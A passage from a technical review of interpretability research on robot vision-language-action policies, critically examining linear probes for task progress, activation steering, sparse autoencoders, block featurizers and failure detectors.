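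$$R_S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\tilde\pi_k,\ \pi^\star_k\big).$$

This test requires the robot to act as it would if the input had changed. That is a stricter standard than in Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, where the robot only had to do more of what the researchers wanted.

### A probe for the time remaining

The researchers applied the three tests to task progress in π0.5. They define progress at step $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ steps as the share of time remaining:

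$$\tau = 1 - \frac{t}{T}.$$

Progress defined this way falls from 1 to 0 as the robot advances, and it requires no hand labeling. The paper acknowledges that the definition does not distinguish elapsed time from completed work.

The policy was π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with 10 tasks and 500 demonstrations of each. At every layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens and trained a linear probe on the average. Progress was easiest to read in the early layers of the vision encoder and the first few layers of the backbone's language model, Gemma. At layer 0 the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.95, and probes of every size clearly beat their shuffled-label controls.

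Next they changed the fruit in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", without changing the images or the robot's pose. A demonstration halfway through moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, so the probe's reading should have gone up to 1, but it hardly changed. By the paper's standard, this probe shows weak but not strong decodability.

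### Why layer 0 cannot combine image and instruction

If layer 0 means $z^0$ in the paper's equations, no linear probe could have passed that test there. The activations follow $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$, starting from $i = 0$, where $f^i$ is the update that a Gemma layer computes. So $z^0$ is the input to the first Gemma layer, before attention has mixed the image tokens with the text tokens.

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the vectors of the image tokens and $e_1,\dots,e_m$ those of the text tokens. Applied to their average, the probe gives

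$$w^\top \bar z^{\,0} + b = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top v_j}_{A(\text{image})} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w^\top e_k}_{B(\text{text})} + b.$$

The reading is a term for the image plus a term for the text. Replacing "pear" with "apple" changes $B$ by a fixed amount, whatever the image shows. But the correct change depends on the image:

| Scene | Correct reading for "pear" | Correct reading for "apple" |
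|---|---|---|
| The pear is halfway to the plate | 0.5 | 1 |
| The apple is halfway to the plate | 1 | 0.5 |

Changing "pear" to "apple" should raise the reading by 0.5 in one scene and lower it by 0.5 in the other. A sum $A + B$ can't do both, and it minimizes squared error by giving 0.75 every time. The fact that the probe's reading doesn't change when the noun is swapped is therefore not evidence about what π0.5 computes from the instruction later on. The $R^2$ of 0.95 shows that one can estimate the time remaining in a familiar task from the look of the scene and the pose of the arm.

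The paper's terms are not entirely consistent, since a figure caption places the same probe on "the first Gemma layer". If the researchers had stored the activations after that layer, one round of attention would already have mixed the tokens. That layer would still have been a poor choice, because when they later trained probes to respond to the instruction, those at layers 0 to 4 showed practically no response. The response appeared around layers 5 and 6, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and declined at the last layer.

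### Training the probe on swapped instructions

For this second kind of probe, the researchers added activations from swapped instructions to the training data, all labelled as $\tau = 1$. With the labels alone, the probe shifted its general level and barely separated the two instructions. They therefore trained it on pairs. If $z_t$ comes from the original instruction and $z'_t$ from the swapped one at the same moment, the pair adds the penalty

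$$\big[\,m(t) + \varphi(z_t) - \varphi(z'_t)\,\big]_+^2,$$

which is zero once the swapped reading exceeds the original by the margin $m(t)$. The margin grows from 0.5 at the start to 2.5 at the end, because the two tasks look alike at first. A further term keeps the readings close to the labels.

At layer 10, the new probe's output stayed near 1 for swapped instructions and fell as usual for the original ones. Its $R^2$ on the original instructions was only 0.33, down from 0.95. This drop cannot be attributed simply to making the probe respond to language, because the layer, the labels and the training objective all changed together. Testing an ordinary probe at layer 10 on the same swaps would have helped separate these causes.

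The paper describes this result as strong decodability, but its own definition requires a probe that handles the altered inputs without retraining, and this one was trained on such inputs. The label is also only a proxy for progress on the requested task. A probe can predict it by detecting that the arm is carrying something other than the requested fruit, without estimating progress at all. The result is still interesting because detecting this mismatch requires both the image and the instruction, so the middle layers of π0.5 do contain information that combines the two.

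The policy did not act on this information. When the researchers swapped the noun in ten episodes of the fruit task, π0.5 reached for the original fruit every time. In October, *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported that probes accurately recovered the requested object from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, while both policies mostly went for the old one.

In these ten episodes, π0.5 continued with the pear under the swapped instruction, so the time until it finished what it was doing did not change. A layer-0 probe reading that ignored the swap therefore matched the policy's behaviour, though not the requested task. Testing whether a probe tracks the request or the behaviour would require a policy that obeys swapped instructions only some of the time.

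### Steering along the progress direction

To test steerability, the researchers tried to make π0.5 act as if it were further along in the task. They edited layer 0 to change the reading by a fifth of the task and tracked the effect with a separate probe at each of the 18 Gemma layers. Progress here means time remaining, so moving forward by a fifth should lower the reading by 0.2, which means subtracting (0.024, 0.032) in the two-entry example. The paper uses the same symbol for the size of the jump and the value to be reached, so the exact edit is unclear.

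Beyond layer 0, the readings were the same as without the edit. The researchers also compared the resulting actions with those at the later moment of the demonstration, in five demonstrations with five injections each. The edited policy's actions remained far from those later actions, while the unedited policy's actions were close to the demonstrated ones. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but acknowledge that they tested only one direction at one layer and one strength.

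This is weak evidence that π0.5 does not use progress. After the edit, the image tokens still show the pear in its old place, so every later layer can recompute the stage of the task from them. The edit was also the smallest one that brings the layer-0 probe's output to the target value. The layer-10 probe has its own weights, and if its direction is at right angles to the edit, its output may not change at all. A policy also does not have to represent the time remaining in order to act. It may just respond to each image, in which case an observer can infer progress from the activations even though the policy does not need it.

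A more general reason why a readable quantity may resist steering comes from Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Let $q$ be a physical quantity, such as the height of the gripper, after the robot has carried out its next actions. A small step $\delta w$ along the probe's direction changes it by about

$$\Delta q \approx \delta\; w^\top \nabla_z q,$$

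where the gradient $\nabla_z q$ describes how the policy turns a change in the activation into movement and so into a change in $q$. Training the probe fits $w$ to the current value of the quantity in recorded data. Nothing in that training makes $w^\top \nabla_z q$ positive, or even different from zero.

Jeong and colleagues measured this on OpenVLA-OFT, at the last layer before the network that outputs the actions. Steering along an ordinary probe's direction for gripper height lowered the gripper by 4.2 millimetres. They then trained a probe to predict the effect of candidate actions and traced its prediction back through the action network to get a second direction. Steering along this one raised the gripper by 9.8 millimetres. Across seven quantities, steering this way worked as intended in 138 of 140 states.

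The wrong sign of the ordinary probe makes sense for a policy that corrects its position, because such a policy should move the gripper down if an edit makes it seem higher than it is. Buurmeijer and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by steering features of the action rather than of the current state. Even the better direction had a limited effect. When Jeong and colleagues used it to push the robot towards a yellow-and-white mug, the robot's path bent by a few centimetres, but it still headed for the white mug that its task required first.

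### Where the progress signal comes from

*Decoding Task Progress* also compares PaliGemma, on which π0.5 is built, with three robot policies: π0.5 before fine-tuning on VLABench, and fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5. Probes could read progress in all four models, but did much better on the robot policies than on PaliGemma, and about equally well on each policy. The researchers infer that training on large collections of robot data establishes the signal and that fine-tuning adds little.

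*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, measures the gap, reporting an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the fine-tuned π0.5 and 0.69 for PaliGemma. Probes on Robometer, a model that judges progress from robot videos but never learned to produce actions, reached 0.63, or 0.76 after fine-tuning on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the advantage of π0.5 to learning actions rather than just watching robots. π0.5 had also seen far more demonstrations of these tasks than the other models, but it did equally well before fine-tuning in the earlier comparison, which suggests that the extra demonstrations are not the whole explanation.

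The score for PaliGemma seems at least as important. Most of the progress signal can be read from this model, which has never controlled a robot, so most of it must come from recognising what the scene looks like at each stage. The August paper argues against this by citing a probe on the raw observations that failed completely on unusual episodes of one task. But that probe's $R^2$ was −2,628, and its predictions were off by 12 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures indicate that the regression was unstable, so it wasn't a fair test of whether the image shows progress. The paper's probes on early layers of the vision encoder are a better baseline, and they predict progress well.

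The claim that a single probe generalises to unseen tasks also needs qualification, because the result depends on which tasks the probe is trained on. When the researchers trained it on some of the ten tasks and tested it on the rest, the best selection of eight training tasks reached an $R^2$ of about 0.85. The average $R^2$ across selections rose from 0.05 with one training task to about 0.37 with three, and then stopped improving.

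### A detector for stalled progress

A reading doesn't have to influence the policy to be useful for monitoring it. The August paper compares the probe's reading with the time that should remain, given the average duration $\mathbb{E}[T\mid\ell]$ of the instructed task:

$$V_\tau(t) = \varphi(z_t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mathbb{E}[T\mid\ell]}\right).$$

If a task normally takes 100 steps, a fraction of 0.4 should remain at step 60. If the robot is stuck and the probe still reads 0.7, the lag $V_\tau$ is 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when this lag exceeds a threshold. Training it requires only successful demonstrations.

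The researchers tested the detector on six tasks by disturbing the camera images partway through an episode with noise, blur, colour shifts or black patches. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a disturbed example gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the detector with SAFE-MLP, a small network trained on labelled examples of disturbed episodes.

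| Test | Scored by | Progress detector | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the detector had not seen | whole episode | 0.851 | 0.917 |
| Tasks the detector had not seen | single prediction | 0.833 | 0.935 |
| Disturbances the detector had not seen | whole episode | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| Disturbances the detector had not seen | single prediction | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The detector does better on new kinds of disturbance and worse on new tasks. However, the formula includes elapsed time. If a useless probe always output 0.5, $V_\tau$ would be $t/\mathbb{E}[T\mid\ell] - 0.5$, which rises steadily, and the highest score in an episode would depend only on how long the episode lasted. Failed episodes usually run until the time limit, so a timer could separate many failures from successes without any activations. Neither paper reports how well a timer would do.

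The October follow-up applied the detector to natural failures, and some of its results show that the probe does matter. With the same clock, the AUROC in simulation was 0.93 for readings from π0.5, 0.88 for PaliGemma and 0.61 for Robometer without fine-tuning. The small gap between π0.5 and PaliGemma again suggests that a detector needs little that is specific to the policy. The alarms tend to come late. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of successful episodes, the detector caught 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

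Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their detector had an average AUROC of 0.78 over six tasks on a real robot arm, the highest of all the detectors they tested. But the six scores they list average 0.72, and those for FAIL-Detect, a competing detector, average 0.76 rather than the reported 0.69. They may have pooled the tasks before scoring, but then the ranking depends on whether the tasks are pooled. Their detector scored lowest, at 0.26, on pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans hardly change the image.

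### What policies keep of earlier images

Progress through a task depends partly on what has already happened, but π0.5 and OpenVLA normally receive only the current images. In *Present but Not Remembered*, published in July, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo-Small, Octo-Base and CronusVLA, three policies that also receive earlier images. They used 250 pairs of consecutive images from BridgeData V2 and examined single predicted actions rather than whole episodes.

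Their probes predict a coarse version $s_{t-1}$ of the previous image from the activations $h$ that belong to the policy's history. One probe predicts this image directly. Another predicts only what is left after a linear prediction $\hat s_{t-1\mid t}$ from the current image has been subtracted:

$$A_1 = R^2\big(h \to s_{t-1}\big), \qquad A_4 = R^2\big(h \to s_{t-1}-\hat s_{t-1\mid t}\big).$$

If the bowl has not moved, the current image already shows its position, and reading that position from the history raises $A_1$ but not $A_4$. $A_1$ was 0.389 for Octo-Small, 0.362 for Octo-Base and 0.142 for CronusVLA, while $A_4$ was 0.019, 0.015 and −0.011, respectively. Liao and Cao conclude that the stored history duplicates information about the present.

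The low $A_4$ may be due as much to the probes as to the policies. At the first layer of Octo-Small, the history tokens come straight from the previous image, yet the probe there had an $R^2$ of only 0.022. A probe that cannot recover an image from its own tokens is unlikely to detect the small differences between two consecutive images. The result does show that successive images in this dataset are very similar, and that it is hard to read anything from the history that is not already in the current image.

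Liao and Cao used activation patching to test whether the history affects the action. They replaced Octo-Small's history activations with those from another episode, measured how far the predicted action moved, and subtracted the movement due to random noise. They did this once with the current image intact and once with it blacked out.

| Layer | Shift with clear image | Shift with black image | Difference |
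|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | +0.090 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | +0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | +0.008 |

The paper states that history influences the action only when the current image is almost entirely lost. The first column does not support this, because the earlier image also changed the action when the current one was clear. At layer 0, the effect was about three quarters as large as with a black image. Only blacking out the current image reliably increased the effect, while blurring it or covering part of it did not. The decline towards the later layers also doesn't mean that the policy discards the history. By layer 6, the tokens that produce the action may already contain the information they use from the history, so replacing it there would be too late to change the action.

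In CronusVLA, by contrast, the history routinely affected the action, and the effect fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current image was blacked out. Inserting another episode's history also moved the action towards that episode's action. The same kind of insertion had a weaker effect in that direction in Octo-Small. Restoring the earlier image's activations during a blackout produced no measurable recovery, but the uncertainty was wide enough that a substantial benefit remains possible.

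Liao and Cao suggest that the policies learned to rely on the current image because the demonstrations rarely required anything else. Only 3 of the 250 pairs contained a natural loss of view that might have made the earlier image necessary. A better test of memory would be a task such as fetching an apple from one of two closed drawers after the robot has watched someone put it there, because the current image would not show which drawer holds the apple.

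## Breaking activations into features, March to October 2026

A linear probe can only find a quantity that someone has labelled, such as the height of the gripper. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. In 2025, Khan and colleagues used an SAE from a language model. From March 2026, several groups trained SAEs on the activations of robot policies themselves.

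### Training an autoencoder and editing its features

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on their five policies, using a design called TopK. For an activation $h$ of length $d$, the SAE computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b.$$

Each of the $m$ rows of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The SAE subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation, multiplies the result by every row, keeps the $k$ largest products and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the remaining $k$ features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Some features stop being selected, so a second term in the training objective trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the others missed. Grant and colleagues set $k$ to 64 and $m$ to four or eight times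 the number of entries in the activation, and used 500,000 activations per SAE.

Suppose $h = (3, 3)$, $b = 0$, $k = 1$, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of $h$ with these directions are 3, 3 and 4.2. Since $k = 1$, only the third feature is kept, and the reconstruction is 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36). The error, $h$ minus the reconstruction, is (0.48, −0.36).

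The features that come out of training are numbered but not labeled with concepts. To find a feature for a concept such as "bowl", Grant and colleagues scored each feature. They took the difference between its activation in tasks with and without a bowl, divided it by the standard deviation, and multiplied the result by how often the feature was among the 64 active ones. They found features for 79 concepts this way. Tasks with a bowl may also differ from the others in their scene or movement, so a high score alone does not show that a feature represents the bowl.

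Editing a feature is a stronger test. The usual edit multiplies the activations of a chosen set $S$ of features by a factor $\alpha$ and adds only the resulting difference to the policy's activation:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i\in S} z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, which is known as ablation, and a value above 1 amplifies it. In the example, ablating the third feature leaves (0.48, −0.36), the part the SAE had not explained. A feature with $z_i = 0$ stays at zero whatever $\alpha$ is, so this edit cannot switch on an inactive feature. For that, researchers add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ to the activation.

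### Why a good reconstruction can stop the robot

One can test an SAE without editing any feature by replacing the policy's activation with the reconstruction and letting the robot continue. Grant and colleagues did this with SAEs trained on the vector of each action token and with SAEs trained on the average over all action tokens. Success rates were as follows:

| Policy | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
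|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The paper summarises the π0.5 result as a fall in success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. The 89.9% matches the average success rate of π0.5 without any SAE. The per-token SAE already lowers success by about 9 percentage points, and averaging lowers it by another 78.

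The small error probably measures how well the SAE reproduced the average, since it was trained on that average. Even a perfect reproduction of the average can be useless to the policy. π0.5 generates 50 actions at once, and Grant and colleagues explain that averaging removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

Flow matching adds a second problem, because each action token starts from its own random noise. If two tokens start at 0.8 and −0.2 and should both reach −0.4, they need velocities of −1.2 and −0.2. If both get the average velocity of −0.7, they end up at 0.1 and −0.9. Even a chunk of 50 identical actions therefore requires 50 different vectors.

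The way the researchers intervened may explain why SmolVLA was insensitive to averaging. As in their injection experiments, they replaced only what each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, so the differences that earlier layers had produced between tokens remained.

The figures for X-VLA and GR00T are also uncertain. Grant and colleagues describe every reconstruction as a full replacement in the section that reports these figures, but they write in the introduction that these two policies tolerate averaging only if the reconstruction is "written back as a residual", meaning that a correction is added to each token's original vector. They report that residual write-back removed the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and GR00T, although the table shows no collapse in the last two. Because this method keeps the original vectors, the recovery is not evidence that the averaged SAE captured what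 the policy needs. In the editing formula above, the correction is exactly zero when $\alpha = 1$.

There are other ways besides averaging to lose important information while adding little error. Suppose one entry of an activation has a variance of 100 across scenes but hardly affects the movement, while another has a variance of 1 and determines whether the arm goes left or right. An SAE that reproduces the first entry exactly and always outputs the mean for the second explains 99% of the variance, but its output lacks the information the policy needs to move the arm to the correct side.

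In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that replacing OpenVLA's layer 16 activation with its SAE reconstruction reduced the success rate from 68% to zero, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. The rate also fell to zero at layer 0, and it was 0.2% at layer 24 and 34.8% at layer 31, the last layer. In π0.5, whose SAEs explained no more of the variance, success stayed above 95% at all eight layers they tested.

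Grant and colleagues had likewise found that OpenVLA failed completely with an SAE at any layer except the last. Both groups attribute this to the model's discrete actions, because a small error can change which of the 256 bins scores highest, and each choice affects the next. But moving to a neighbouring bin should be harmless, since it changes the movement by a fraction of a millimetre, so the explanation requires jumps to distant bins or errors that build up. Jin and colleagues observed something like this. The failed policies usually output movements close to zero, after which the camera image stopped changing and the robot stayed still.

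Grant and colleagues also point out that SAEs work in OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers. This is suggestive, but OpenVLA-OFT also has a different attention mask and produces all its actions in a single pass, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bins.

### General features and memorised episodes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a policy's features apply across tasks. They mainly studied two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations from many different places. They averaged all the tokens at each timestep into one vector because they consider the timestep, rather than the token, the natural unit for robot data.

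Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features to be interpretable, meaning that their activation coincided with a recognisable event or visual state. In the LIBERO version, feature 1129 becomes active when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 1902 is active in between, while the robot carries the object, and feature 128 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Other interpretable features are active throughout one episode or in one particular scene, and they call these memorised.

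To sort thousands of features, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorised ones by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to four measurements: how many times the feature switches on per episode ($\bar o$), the share of episodes in which it is active ($c$), its average strength ($\bar a$) and how long it stays on relative to the episode ($\bar\ell$). For LIBERO, the result was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell\,\big),$$

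where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The table gives totals over four backbone layers of π0.5 and five layers of OpenVLA.

| Policy and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These percentages probably overstate memorisation. A feature for an object that occurs in only one of LIBERO's 40 tasks can be active in only about 2.5% of episodes. If the other measurements are the same, its odds of being classified as general are almost six times lower than those of a feature active in every episode, even if it responds to the object wherever it appears. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier mislabels some general but rare features. The classifier labelled nearly all the hand-labelled examples correctly when each was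 held out in turn, but Swann and colleagues had excluded ambiguous features from that set.

Averaging may have a similar effect. The two or three camera images supply hundreds of tokens and the instruction only about 21, so the average mostly reflects the images, and training an SAE on it probably favors features for whole scenes.

Swann and colleagues prefer to compare the percentages between models, and conclude that larger and more varied datasets produce more general features. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the percentages for LIBERO and DROID come from separate classifiers with different weights. OpenVLA shares the classifier fitted to π0.5 on LIBERO, which uses raw activation strength, and this may be on a different scale in the two policies. OpenVLA was also fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, while the recordings came from LIBERO-Goal. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since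 combined the four measurements with three others to compare VLAs with world-action models, which also predict future images.

Within one policy and dataset, the evidence that fine-tuning reduces generality is weak. The features' median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps on DROID and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps the action expert's errors from altering the backbone.

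Swann and colleagues steered the policy by adding the direction of one feature to every token at layer 5 of the backbone, from the tenth timestep to the end of the episode. With feature 128, the one for being above an object, the robot approached the object and hovered there without grasping it. With feature 1902, the one for carrying, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Each feature had its effect in three different tasks. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* failed to produce a similar jump ahead by editing layer 0. The jump with feature 1902 suggests that the policy does use some information about the stage of the task, although not necessarily the time remaining.

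Many other features with equally clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when Swann and colleagues steered with them. The March version of their paper reports steering only in simulation. Grant and colleagues say a later conference version reports steering π0.5's choice of object on a physical DROID robot with an empty prompt. An empty prompt doesn't specify an object, so that experiment would not show that a feature can override an instruction.

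### Suppressing features tied to events

Swann and colleagues named features by watching videos, which is slow and cannot show that a feature matters. Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movement instead, reducing each path of the hand to the few points needed to approximate it with straight lines. These points tend to fall at grasps, releases and changes of direction. They grouped similar points within each task into events, then looked for features whose activation spiked, rose or fell when these events occurred.

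They then ablated the top features one at a time and compared the effect with that of ablating the features with the highest average activation over the whole task, and with that of ablating features drawn at random from those that were ever active. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy and layer | No edit | Tied to events | Highest average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
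| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events clearly mattered more than the others, and three of them accounted for nearly all of the drop. The size of the edit does not explain this, because ablating the features with the highest average activation did much less damage, even though removing $z_i d_i$ changes the model's activation most when a feature is strongly active.

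In π0.5's expert, choosing features by event had no advantage. Ablating almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from completing its task. At layer 5, only about 150 of the SAE's 1,024 features were ever active, and each token used 64 of them, so an average feature was on more than 40% of the time. Removing one of these is more like removing a part that nearly every movement needs than like deleting a concept. Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from another test, in which ablating features chosen for one task's events did about as much damage in other tasks.

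Grant and colleagues also found this all-or-nothing pattern in their ablations. For π0.5, removing a single feature had no effect in 54% of concept-task combinations, while in most of the expert's layers, at least 40% of ablations cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. Across the five policies, the share with no effect ranged from 28% for SmolVLA to 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept. Another possible reason is that some ablated features were not among the 64 active ones, so removing them changed nothing.

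Scaling a feature up moderately can change a movement without making the task fail. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature at layer 5 of the expert by 1.5, π0.5 lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and succeeded in all 30 trials. Scaling up another feature raised the lift in a different task by 7.2 centimetres, with 20 successes in 20 trials. They had screened six features for each task. The feature used in the bowl task had been selected at random, so its usefulness did not come from a connection to an event.

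π0.5 was fine-tuned on a physical arm to approach either red or yellow chips, with the layout varied so that the policy had to find the right colour. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 left the hand farther from the chips named in the prompt. It did not make the robot reliably choose the other colour, so the experiment shows that these features affect the approach, but not that they encode the target.

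### Features with several dimensions

An SAE feature is a single direction, so it can vary only in strength. The position of a hand or the opening of a gripper may need more room. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), published in October, therefore uses block-sparse featurizers, in which each feature is a small subspace. Leaving out the offsets and writing activations as rows, the two reconstructions are

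$$\hat x_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g\, d_g, \qquad \hat x_{\text{block}} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathbf{z}_g\, D_g.$$

The block version replaces the SAE's single number $z_g$ and single direction $d_g$ with a vector $\mathbf{z}_g$ of $b$ numbers and a matrix $D_g$ of $b$ directions. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $\mathbf{z}_g$ and sets the rest to zero, so the numbers in a block are on or off together. The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its values indicate which variant it is. With $b = 1$, this is an ordinary TopK SAE that also allows negative values.

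A helix winds through three dimensions, but one number is enough to locate a point on it. An SAE covers the helix with many features, each active on a short stretch, and someone then has to discover that these features belong together. A single block with $b = 3$ can instead contain the entire curve.

The researchers trained both kinds on about 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes. Each block had three dimensions and 21 blocks were active at a time, giving 63 active coordinates, the same number as in the SAEs. The researchers kept every image, word and joint-state token separate, which makes it possible to see where a feature is active. In layer 3 of π0.5, one block responds to containers in both camera views and to the words for them, with different words in different parts of the block. Another block in π0.5 varies with the position of the hand, which the policy receives only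 as joint angles. The hand-position example is weak evidence that the block represents position, because it comes from a single episode in which nearly everything changes steadily over time.

For steering, they placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2, an open VLA, to pick up one of them. They then searched for a small set of features that, when edited, would turn the first predicted movement towards the other object. Recovery in the table is the shift produced by editing these features, as a share of the shift produced by copying in the complete activation. It was measured on 52 comparisons not used in the search. Fisher blocks come from training that penalises a reconstruction error more if it changes the predicted action, because plain squared error ignores this effect.

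| Edited tokens | Method | Features edited | Dimensions edited | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, layer 3 | blocks | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| | Fisher blocks | 2.56 | 7.7 | 78.9% |
| | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image, layer 7 | blocks | 20.40 | 61 | 84.6% |
| | Fisher blocks | 16.33 | 49 | 88.3% |
| | SAE | 36.25 | 36 | 97.3% |
| Action readout, layer 23 | blocks | 1.00 | 3 | 99.7% |
| | Fisher blocks | 1.08 | 3.2 | 83.9% |
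| | SAE | 1.00 | 1 | 98.2% |

Edits needed fewer blocks than SAE features, so the researchers describe blocks as more compact. But each block has three dimensions, and the SAE edits used fewer dimensions in total at all three places. The SAE edits also recovered more of the full effect on the image tokens (97.3%, against 84.6% for blocks) and nearly as much at the other two places. The search stopped adding features once an edit reached 75% of the full effect, so the SAE edits might have recovered more with a few more features.

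The evidence for blocks is stronger in complete episodes. The researchers told the policy to put one object in the basket while they edited the noun token to redirect it to the other. With blocks, the robot went for the second object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, it went for the second object in 53 trials and put it in the basket in 45. Because the objects and the basket changed position in every trial, these features cannot simply stand for "left" or "right". Buurmeijer and colleagues' trials with the banana and the fork had not ruled out that explanation. Editing the noun token, at least, seems to change which object the policy targets.

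### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Block 1515, in layer 9 of π0.5, is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp, and the same researchers used it to search the training data. In their own recordings, it was active in 56 of 81 moments of recovery and in none of 25 successful grasps. When they ran the search on all of DROID, it flagged segments, typically about a second long, in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes.

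They then fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID but ignored the training error for every chunk of actions that overlapped a flagged moment. This removed 1.38% of the action tokens. For comparison, they trained other policies after removing about as many tokens at random or by other methods, including nearest neighbours in activation space and estimates of each example's influence on recovery. To test recovery, someone closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, and the researchers timed how long the robot took to reopen it.

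| Frames selected by | Time to reopen | Success in undisturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| no masking | 3.13 s | 90% |
| random choice | 4.34 s | 100% |
| difference of means | 5.01 s | 65% |
| nearest neighbours | 3.45 s | 100% |
| influence estimates | 5.74 s | 100% |
| block 1515 | 12.93 s | 100% |

These are averages over 15 disturbed and 20 undisturbed trials per policy. The paper's text instead gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials. The delay is large in both versions, and the policy still worked normally when nobody disturbed it. The conclusion describes the behaviour as "delayed", which fits the measurements better than the abstract's description of it as removed.

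The experiment does not show that the method needs blocks, because none of the comparisons selected frames with an SAE feature. The difference of means and the nearest neighbours were also limited to averaged tokens. A simpler comparison would be to select the frames in which the gripper has closed completely, which it usually cannot do while holding something. The result also does not establish that π0.5 uses block 1515 to recover. The researchers did not edit the block while the robot was running, and a feature that only responds to an empty, closed gripper would have selected much the same frames.

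## Detecting and correcting failures from internal states, June 2025 to November 2026

A robot that has missed its grasp often carries on as if it were holding the object. A system that detects the mistake could stop the robot in time. Like the task-progress detector, it can be useful even if the policy does not use the information the detector reads. Researchers used to train most such detectors separately for each task, which is impractical for a policy that accepts any instruction.

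### A running failure score

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a single detector on several tasks and tested it on others. It reads the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts the activations into action tokens or a flow velocity. At each timestep, the detector combines the vectors there into one vector $e_t$. A small network $g$ and a sigmoid $\sigma$ turn this into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum of these numbers so far:

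$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

If the first three steps get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the running score is 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.9. Training needs only the outcome $y_i$ of each episode, which is 1 for a failure:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big].$$

This pushes the score towards its maximum at every step of a failed episode, including the steps before anything went wrong, and towards zero in a successful one. Another version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a small network with a memory.

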